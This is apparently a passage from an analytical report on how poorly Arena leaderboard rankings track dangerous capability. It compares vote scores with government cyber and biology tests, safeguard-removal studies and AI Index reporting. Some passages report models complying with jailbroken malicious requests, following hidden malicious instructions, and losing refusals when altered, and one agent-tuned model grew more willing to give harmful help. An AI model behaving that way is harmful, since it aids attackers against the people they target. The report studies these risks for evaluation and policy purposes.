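If the true correlation between rank and misbehaviour is 0.6, Arena scores are almost perfectly reliable and the safety test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.42. With 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 could be due to chance, so a study of that size would probably miss the relation.

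Comparing models that start with the same knowledge avoids some of these problems. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents the same untuned 30-billion-parameter model and six days to turn it into a useful assistant. The instructions did not mention safety. Visitors then compared the ten resulting models in anonymous battles, and the researchers calculated scores with Arena's formula and style control.

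They also used a test called StrongREJECT to measure how much useful help each model gave with harmful requests. A higher score means more harmful help. The untuned model scored 16.9. Three of the ten trained models were worse, with scores of 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, and the other seven scored 12.2 or less. Visitors had ranked the three worst models seventh, second and eighth. Their average place was 5.7, close to the 5.5 expected if votes were unrelated to harmful help. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but no one could have told from the votes that the second-place model was one of the three worst.

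In the next stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 votes from its own model's battles and had three more days to improve the model. Eight of the ten models gained points relative to a reference model that NVIDIA had trained from the same starting point. Visitors preferred the new version of the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which gained 68 points. But it was also much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its results on ability tests fell, mostly because many answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read. The agent was free to use other data, so the votes may not have caused these changes.

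## Direct tests of dangerous ability in highly ranked open models

Two government bodies, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), directly test what a particular model could help an attacker do. Correlations across a dozen models don't show this. The two bodies give models hacking tasks, measure how far each one gets, and check whether it refuses. Many of the open-weight models they have tested are Chinese, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones.

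### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as attackers

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The same day, the model took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, the code for the part of a website that visitors see. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports a score of 1679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1618. On the text leaderboard, Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

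A week later the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into an attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

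| Model | ExploitBench | Average step reached in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable US models, average | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |

The last stage of ExploitBench is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The leading US models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Converting the scores to odds puts the gap on a scale like Arena's:

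400 × log₁₀((0.762/0.238) ÷ (0.322/0.678)) ≈ 330 points

Kimi K3 was therefore about 330 points behind the average for the US models at writing attacks in the same month that it led Arena's front-end board by 48 points. The two gaps measure different things, and the US models in the average may not be the ones Kimi K3 beat on Arena.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows a more direct comparison. On 17 June 2026, the day after its release, it ranked second on Arena's web development board, behind Claude Fable 5, as Willison noted. That put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it against.

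| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 came last on all three tests. PortBench doesn't test attacks, so the web development board had overstated GLM-5.2's general programming ability as well as its hacking ability.

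A model can be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

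### Seven older models on science and hacking

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking alongside those of six earlier models. The table adds each model's rank on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. The ranks date from a year after the tests, so only their order matters here. GPQA is the science test, CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles.

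| Model | Place on Arena | GPQA | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 123 | 83.8% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 138 | 81.3% | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 144 | 79.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 153 | 78.8% | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 175 | 72.6% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| gpt-oss | 227 | 71.2% | 42.2% | 49.5% |

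The models' order on Arena matches their order on science questions exactly, but its rank correlation with their average score on the two cyber tests is only 0.29. OpenAI's gpt-oss ranks lowest on Arena and has the lowest science score, but it beat all three DeepSeek models on both cyber tests.

Some of this is luck, since DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4 are only half a point apart on GPQA. Arena also lists a version of Opus 4 that reasons before answering, in 128th place. With that version in the table, the correlation falls to 0.89 for science and rises to 0.54 for hacking. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but in this group Arena was a good guide to scientific knowledge, which did not reliably predict the ability to hack.

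### How many months open models are behind

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open and proprietary models in months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best proprietary models released four months before it. In the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier than GLM-5.2. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

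This gap gives defenders time to use the best proprietary models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar ability in a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. A tie on Arena between an open model and a proprietary one suggests that defenders have no time left, which would have been wrong for Kimi K3.

Arena did better with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests, some of them private, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On Arena's text board, V4 Pro was 23 points above GPT-5 at its high setting in November and 45 points below Opus 4.6, so visitors' votes matched CAISI's estimate more closely than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks did. CAISI's own scale put V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6. On both scales, 400 points means a tenfold change in odds, but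 CAISI's scale measures the odds of solving a task rather than winning a vote.

Price also affects misuse. UK AISI estimated that a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Extra runs help only with steps the model sometimes completes. V4 Pro did worse in the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

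### Refusals in cyberattack and biology

In September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak to ask DeepSeek's models for help with openly malicious tasks. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Yet visitors to Arena rank R1-0528 slightly above Claude Opus 4, one of the US models CAISI evaluated.

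CAISI's announcement included a statement from the US commerce secretary that the report showed American AI dominating, which gives readers reason to check its findings against other evidence. On cyber ability, UK AISI's results agree with CAISI's, since GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on both UK AISI's short tasks and CAISI's tests. CAISI also reported some results in GLM-5.2's favour, including that it resisted hijacking better than other open models.

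GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a purpose. Kimi K3 also attempted such work. Security researchers do the same tasks for good reasons, so a model that refused all of them would be less useful to defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The result is therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but little evidence of its ability in biology. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyberattacks.

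### Open models without their safeguards

A test of the released version of an open-weight model shows only the minimum help a determined person could get, because users can easily remove the model's refusals. CAISI acknowledges this and did not test altered versions. For GLM-5.2, this omission matters more for biology than for cyberattacks, because the released model refused no requests to write cyberattacks.

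Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models with and without safeguards. They used five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each version they calculated

effective dangerous ability = share of hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests answered

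The knowledge questions came from WMDP. In biology, the smallest Llama model answered about 55% correctly and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while altered versions answered up to 95%. A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance, so at 95% compliance the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With safeguards, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the safety gap, the difference in score between the altered and original versions, widened with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families.

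The formula overstates small models' knowledge. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right and score 0.24 at the same compliance. After a correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest Llama model and about 80% for the largest, which makes the effect of size stronger. But WMDP tests only knowledge, so the scores may overstate how much practical help any of these models could give. Both families date from 2024, and other families may behave differently.

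Arena rank is a better guide within such a family. In November 2026, the five Llama models ranked 409th, 380th, 354th, 274th and 252nd, from smallest to largest, and their knowledge of hazardous biology increased in the same order. Someone choosing among them for harmful purposes would have reason to pick the highest-ranked one, although the original versions mostly look equally safe.

Some developers have tested how dangerous a hostile user could make their models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyber tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions still did worse than o3, a proprietary model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.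 This kind of test informs the decision to publish weights much better than a count of refusals does, but OpenAI was evaluating its own release.

Google's published comparison of Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 measures safeguards by counting how often each model broke content rules. Google also used multiple-choice questions to test Gemma 3's knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, which it described as low. Neither result shows what an altered Gemma 4 could do, and CAISI and UK AISI did not include Gemma 4 in the reports described here. On its coding board for ordinary chat, Arena (2026) scored Gemma 4 31B at 1498 in May and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1500. These close scores do not show that the two models are equally good at hacking.

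Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of its own tests. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate the model and then published the weights. Two weeks is much shorter than the four to seven months that UK AISI measured.

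### Why one danger score misleads

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no single number can express how dangerous a model is. They tested 12 models on chemistry and biology through the developers' own services. They measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and defence with conversations in which an AI attacker pressed for dangerous help over five rounds. They used another 200 requests to measure how often a model gave no usable content and how harmful its other answers were. The last column multiplies this severity by the share of requests answered.

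| Model | Chemistry questions right | Defence, out of 100 | Requests not answered | Severity of answers, out of 100 | Severity × share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

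If the last column were a ranking of danger, GPT-3.5 Turbo would come first, although it knows by far the least chemistry, and Claude Opus 4.8 would come last, although its answers were the most severe. Jin and colleagues therefore report knowledge, defence and harm separately. They also point out that the scores have different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

Kimi K3's defence score is nearly equal to GPT-5.5's, although the government found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed offensive hacking. The two results are compatible because they cover different subjects. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and still let it write attacks on software, so reports should state the subject even for a score that measures only safeguards.

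Three Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of conversational turns, probably because a filter on Anthropic's servers, separate from the models, had removed the answer. In conversations with no empty replies, the older Claude Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score, while Opus 4.8 still scored 98.5. If Anthropic published the weights of both Claude models, Opus 4 would lose most of its apparent advantage even before anyone altered it.

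The severity scores are the weakest part of the study. The AI judge rated answers for completeness, practicality, availability of materials and novelty, but did not rate correctness separately, so a confident but wrong answer could score well. This may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is so close to the others. Three human experts gave severity scores about 18 points lower than the judge's on average. The judge's defence scores were about 24 points higher than the experts', and the gap was largest for the least safe conversations. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

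### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on the text board that month. Few Arena prompts concern cyberattacks or pathogens, so Mythos would presumably score about the same, or slightly higher if Fable's filters sometimes blocked harmless questions.

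The two versions differ in how much a single user could get from them and in who those users are. A rough estimate of misuse is

successful misuses = users × share who want to do harm × share of those who get past the safeguards

The figures below are invented. They assume that one user in 100,000 wants to do harm and that safeguards stop 99% of such people.

| Same model, released as | Users | People who want to do harm | Successful misuses |
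|---|---|---|---|
| A public service with safeguards | 10 million | 100 | 1 |
| A restricted service without them | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open weights | 10 million | 100 | 100 |

Every row has the same model and Arena score, but the estimated misuse varies by a factor of a thousand. In this example, the version without safeguards is the safest because so few people can use it. A stolen account or careless vetting could reverse that. Attackers would probably seek out the open version, so its true figure could be higher than 100.

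CAISI tested the US models' cyber ability with the companies' outer filters switched off, to measure the most each model could do. So an ordinary customer would probably get less than GPT-5.5's 40.7% on ExploitBench, while anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2 and get its 21.4%. GLM-5.2 could therefore be more useful to a criminal despite its lower score.

### Where the tests fall short

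Testers may not get a model to perform at its best. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Small choices can affect scores. For example, Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's scores on maths tests by 5% to 10%. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was also 3 points higher in the Kimi K3 assessment than in CAISI's report from two weeks earlier. An attacker with months to work on one model could improve its performance by more than these differences.

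The cyber tests are also narrow. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relies only on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws, all in one piece of software. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. Real companies may be harder to attack, though many small ones also have nobody watching for intruders.

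Biology tests measure the ability to cause harm less directly. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions that Jin and colleagues used concerned specific hazards, and the rest covered the science that someone would need to learn first. Laboratory evidence is rarer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models have written protocols for experiments that proved feasible in a real laboratory, and that they now beat human experts at solving laboratory problems. But advice that works for a trained scientist may not be enough for a beginner. To test this, researchers would have to give beginners a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without the model, and none of these government reports on open models included such a trial.

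## How reports and rules use leaderboard standing to judge risk

Government institutes have examined only a few of the models on Arena, whose text leaderboard listed 316 in February 2026. Officials and journalists need other evidence for the rest, and a published summary of the rankings is the easiest to get. Some laws and bills also refer to a model's performance without saying exactly how to measure it.

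### A 39-point lead reported as 2.7%

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Arena scores to compare countries and to compare closed (proprietary) models with open-weight ones. In March 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1464, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 1454. The report puts the US lead over China at 39 points, or 2.7%, and the lead of closed models over open ones at 49 points, or 3.4%.

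The rating formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 56% of decisive votes against the Chinese model and 57% against GLM-5. The report's percentages cannot be interpreted this way because, like any percentage of an Arena score, they change if the scale starts somewhere else. For the same reason, the 2.7% figure does not mean that the Chinese model has 97.3% of the American one's ability, though a reader could easily take it that way.

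| Change to every score | US–China gap | Closed–open gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Add 1,000 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Expected share of votes for the leader, in every case | 56% | 57% |

The percentage gap also depends on which model's score is the denominator. The highlights at the start of the chapter give the closed–open gap as 3.3% instead of 3.4%, probably because 49 points is 3.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's score and 3.4% of GLM-5's. The two scores are equally reasonable denominators.

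Percentages also make old and new gaps hard to compare. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna, then the best open model, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. A 174-point lead over a model with GLM-5's score would be 12.0%, although the leading model would win 73% of decisive votes in both cases.

Stanford HAI gives no margin of error for either gap. In Arena's table of 26 February, the margin was ±8 points for the top model and ±9 for the best ByteDance model. If the margins were similar in March, the US lead was 39 ± 12 points, which is equivalent to a win rate between 54% and 57%. The lead was therefore real but small on the prompts that visitors type.

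The chapter's highlights describe the 39-point gap between the countries as "effectively closed" and the 49-point gap between open and closed models as having "reopened". These words refer to trends, since the best open model was only 7 points behind in August 2024. But the best Chinese model was only 5 points behind in February 2025, so by the same standard the gap between the countries had reopened too.

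Stanford HAI cites the audit by Singh and colleagues to warn that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It repeats this warning in the highlights, where hurried readers are most likely to see it. It also notes that the answers visitors prefer may not be correct, and it recommends using Arena alongside other measures.

The chapter's overview is less careful. It says that capability no longer clearly distinguishes top models, but the chapter's own results differ by test. The top 15 models on MMLU-Pro scored within about 4 percentage points of each other, while the top 15 on a test of calling software tools were spread over 21 points.

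### Mistakes in the highlights and in retellings

Some errors were already in the report. The highlights say that six of the top ten models on Arena were closed-weight, but all ten were proprietary in Arena's February table, as was every model in the chapter's own chart of the top 15. Anyone who relied on the highlights would have wrongly thought that four of the top ten models were available to download.

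The chapter also describes one result in three ways. On different pages, DeepSeek R1 "trailed" the leading US model by 5 points in February 2025, "matched" it, or "matched and surpassed" it. Calling such a small gap a tie would have been safest.

Other errors came in when people summarised the report. Stanford HAI wrote that four companies were within 25 points of each other, and then listed six companies as being in the top tier:

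| Company | Best score, March 2026 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1503 | 0 |
| xAI | 1495 | 8 |
| Google | 1494 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 1424 | 79 |

*What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts all six companies within 25 points of each other. They span 79 points, so Anthropic's model would win about 61% of decisive votes against DeepSeek's, not the 54% or less that a 25-point gap implies. The two companies that the summary wrongly places in the leading group are both Chinese and release open-weight models, so the mistake affects the comparisons that matter most to people worried about the spread of dangerous abilities.

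Accounts of Arena results often omit that the scores record which answers website visitors liked. Stanford HAI's highlight about the two countries refers to a "performance gap" and does not mention Arena. UNU repeats the 2.7% figure under a heading about surging capability. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, a news article in Fortune, correctly gives the gap as 39 Arena points but describes the scores only as a measure of relative performance. The phrase "nearly erased" in the headline came from Stanford's own summary.

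A more useful sentence for a report like this would be "Visitors to Arena preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one in about 56% of decisive votes, give or take 2 percentage points." It is only slightly longer, but it describes what was measured and doesn't depend on the scale.

### Both gaps in late 2026

The gaps have changed a lot since March. The table uses the scores that IT之家 published for three later weeks, with the leader's expected share of decisive votes in brackets.

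| Week | Leader | Best Chinese model | US–China gap | Best open model | Closed–open gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (AI Index) | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | Dola-Seed-2.0, 1464 | 39 (56%) | GLM-5, 1454 | 49 (57%) |
| 27 July to 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1509 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 1496 | 13 (52%) | Kimi K3, 1485 | 24 (53%) |
| 31 August to 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1489 | 18 (53%) | Kimi K3, 1489 | 18 (53%) |
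| 23 to 29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 (56%) | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 (56%) |

The US–China gap was 39 points in both March and late November. Stanford HAI's method would put the gap at 2.7% for March and 2.6% for November because the Chinese model's score was higher in November, although the predicted split of votes is the same.

Measuring the closed–open gap requires checking which models people can download. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 1483 in late November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it is also open. Qwen 3.8 Max, which came between them at 1484, doesn't count as open because Arena's licence labels in September showed Alibaba's highest-ranked models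 as proprietary.

IT之家 lists only the top ten and the Chinese models below them, so it could have left out an open model from another country between 11th and 21st place. This is unlikely, because all eight open-licence models in the top 50 of Arena's September table came from Chinese companies. The highest-ranked open model from elsewhere, made by Nvidia, was 55th.

That table also shows that the closed–open gap depends on whether scores are adjusted for style. Without style control, the leader scored 1508, the best open model, from Z.ai, scored 1475, and Kimi K3 scored 1472. The gap was therefore 33 points, compared with 18 in the style-controlled table from about two weeks earlier, though new votes may account for a few points of the difference.

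Models described as "open" also differ greatly in how hard they are to run. In its announcement *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot AI (月之暗面) says that anyone may download Kimi K3 and use it for internal research or in products, with licence terms for other uses. But the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at four bits each, far more than any home computer has. A criminal group could rent servers to run it, but a lone amateur would find a smaller model much easier to use.

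Kimi K3's score hardly changed between September and November. The gap more than doubled because Google released models that voters liked better. Someone could do at least as much harm with Kimi K3 in November as in September, so a widening gap is no reason to worry less about an open model. The wider gap may mean that defenders have better tools than attackers, but only if the new closed models are also better at defence, which the text board doesn't test.

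### Performance clauses in California and the European Union

Most AI laws that single out powerful models identify them by training compute, since a developer can calculate it before the model exists. A few also consider performance, so that an efficient model isn't exempt just because it took less compute to train.

California's SB 1047 was a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its first version, from February 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure leading models. The details were to come from industry best practice and standards organisations. Another clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, which would have made it harder for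 developers to avoid the law through a low score on a single test.

The bill neither mentioned nor excluded preference votes and leaderboards. Arena is in common use, and Stanford HAI includes it in its chapter on benchmarks, so a regulator would have had to decide whether to count it. That decision could have changed which models the bill covered. Gemma 4 26B-A4B had about the same Arena score as GPT-5 at its high setting, but a much lower score on the Intelligence Index. If GPT-5 had been the standard of comparison, a regulator who used votes would have covered the small Gemma model, and one who used ability tests probably would not have. On the earlier assumption of 15 trillion training tokens, training that model took about a three-hundredth of the compute in the bill's threshold.

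Legislators later removed the performance clause, and the version they passed relied on compute and cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, also defines them by compute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, considers a model's performance as well as its training compute when judging risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. Another is "benchmarks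 and evaluations of capabilities", which includes how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use.

Annex XIII doesn't mention preference votes. Its wording covers autonomy and the use of tools, which points towards ability tests, because votes on chat answers reveal little about either. But it wouldn't stop the Commission from considering an Arena score as one piece of evidence among several. A popular model might also qualify through its number of users, and a high rank could be a rough early sign of wide use.

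The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Leaderboards may appeal as evidence because they also compare models with the best, but using them this way raises the same problem as Kimi K3's widening gap. If regulators measured capability by closeness to the top of the text board, a model could fall below the threshold when a competitor released something better, even if people could still download it and do the same damage.

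### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when someone judges a model dangerous because leaderboard voters like it. This typically happens when a small, pleasant chatbot ranks near much more capable systems.

Meta did not offer the high-ranking experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for download, so its ranking could have led to a serious misjudgment of risk. An official who saw only the ranking would have concluded that anyone could download a model second only to Google's best. In March 2026, the AI Index gave Meta's best score as 1335, 82 points below the score Meta had advertised. Style control and later votes may explain some of the difference.

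National comparisons can also produce false alarms. Kimi K3 was ahead of the leading US models on Arena's front-end code board when the American and British institutes tested it, but they found it far behind those models at writing attacks. A reader who learns that China has "nearly erased" the US lead may wrongly assume that this includes hacking.

False alarms can lead governments to restrict useful open models and to burden small developers with rules meant for the largest companies. They can also take up the time of the few people who know how to test for dangerous abilities. If false alarms happen often, officials may stop paying attention to real warnings.

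### False reassurance

A low rank or no rank does not show that a system is safe. Arena's text board leaves out several kinds of system that could be more dangerous than those it lists.

Restricted models are the clearest example of what leaderboards leave out. Arena's changelog records well over a hundred additions to its boards between late April and late October 2026, including many Claude models, but no version of Claude Mythos. In April, the day after Rogelberg's article, Fortune carried an Associated Press report by Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien that the White House chief of staff would meet Anthropic's chief executive about the company's "dangerous new Mythos model". The White House was already concerned about this model when the press was comparing countries by the scores of Claude Opus 4.6. Models that companies use only internally are missing for the same reason.

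Specialised models may produce nothing that visitors to a chat leaderboard could vote on. Evo 2, for example, is trained on DNA and produces genetic sequences instead of conversation. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data because they worried about misuse. Nobody could have learned of that danger from a chat leaderboard. Such models can also be small enough to fall below legal compute thresholds.

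The board also omits copies of open models that people have trained to stop refusing requests. If someone entered such a copy, it might score about the same as the original because so few visitors ask for anything dangerous, but it would be far more useful to a criminal.

Agents cause a subtler problem, because here the board does list the model but tests it without the equipment that makes it powerful. Arena itself distinguishes the two in places. Its changelog has separate entries on the coding board for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The late-November tables show how much the kind of work matters for one closed model and one open model:

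| Board | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Expected share of votes for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1502 ± 8 | 1483 ± 8 | 53% |
| Web development | 1822 ± 15 | 1683 ± 9 | 69% |
| Agent (effect on working sessions) | 27.4% | 3.9% | No paired votes |

IT之家 cautions against comparing scores from different boards, and the agent figures use a different scale. But the models' ranks also vary between boards. Fable 5.2 was eighth on the text board and first on the other two, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 27th on the text board and 17th and 24th on the others. Someone who examined only the top five models on the text board would have missed Fable 5.2, which did best at long tasks.

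A low rank can also reflect refusals or a dry manner instead of a lack of ability.

### Rankings as a way to choose what to test

Even so, rankings can help testers decide which models to examine first. They are free for governments to use and cover hundreds of models, including open models from small companies that few others evaluate. Across the whole field, Arena scores correlate closely with general capability, so a new open model that scores 100 points above the previous best would almost certainly warrant further testing.

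In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 models, 20 of which have a serious dangerous ability, and testers have time to assess 60. Testing 60 models at random would find 6 of the 20 on average. If 15 of the 20 ranked in the top 60, testing the top 60 would find those 15, so even an imperfect ranking could more than double what testers find. They would still miss five dangerous models, so they would need to reserve some time for models that other evidence suggests may be dangerous, such as high training compute, a developer's own warnings, or strong results on agent tasks.

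The costs of the two mistakes should affect where testers draw the line. If an assessment costs $50,000, and finding a dangerous model in time prevents $10 million of harm on average, an assessment is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one is above

50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

When false reassurance does much more harm than a false alarm, testers should accept many false alarms to avoid one false reassurance. They would then have good reason to add a model to the list because it ranks high, but little reason to remove one because it ranks low.

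A model can also rank highly before its weights are released, which leaves testers a short time to examine it while its developer can still decide to withhold them. Kimi K3 topped the front-end code board on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI made it available through its own service. The American and British institutes published their assessment a week later, and the weights came out on 27 July. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined the web development board on 23 October, about two weeks before TechNode reported the release of its weights. The institutes may have had reasons other than the ranking for choosing Kimi K3, and testers get no such time when a developer publishes the weights on the first day.

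A rule based on rank can drop a model whose score has barely changed. Kimi K3 was 13th on the text board in early August, 12th in early September and 22nd in late November, with scores of 1485, 1489 and 1488. A rule that covered the top 20 would have included it in September and dropped it by late November. It would be better to compare new models with one that testers have already found to be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, so testers could examine any open model that scores no more than, say, 20 points below it on any of the main boards. In November, this would have included Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which were 5 and 6 points below it on the text board.

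Such a rule would work better as a testing institute's practice than as a law. If a high score brought legal duties, a developer could keep its model off Arena, or try to lower its score by entering a version that gives curt answers. Most companies want a high rank too much to do this, but the few with something to hide would have the strongest reason to.
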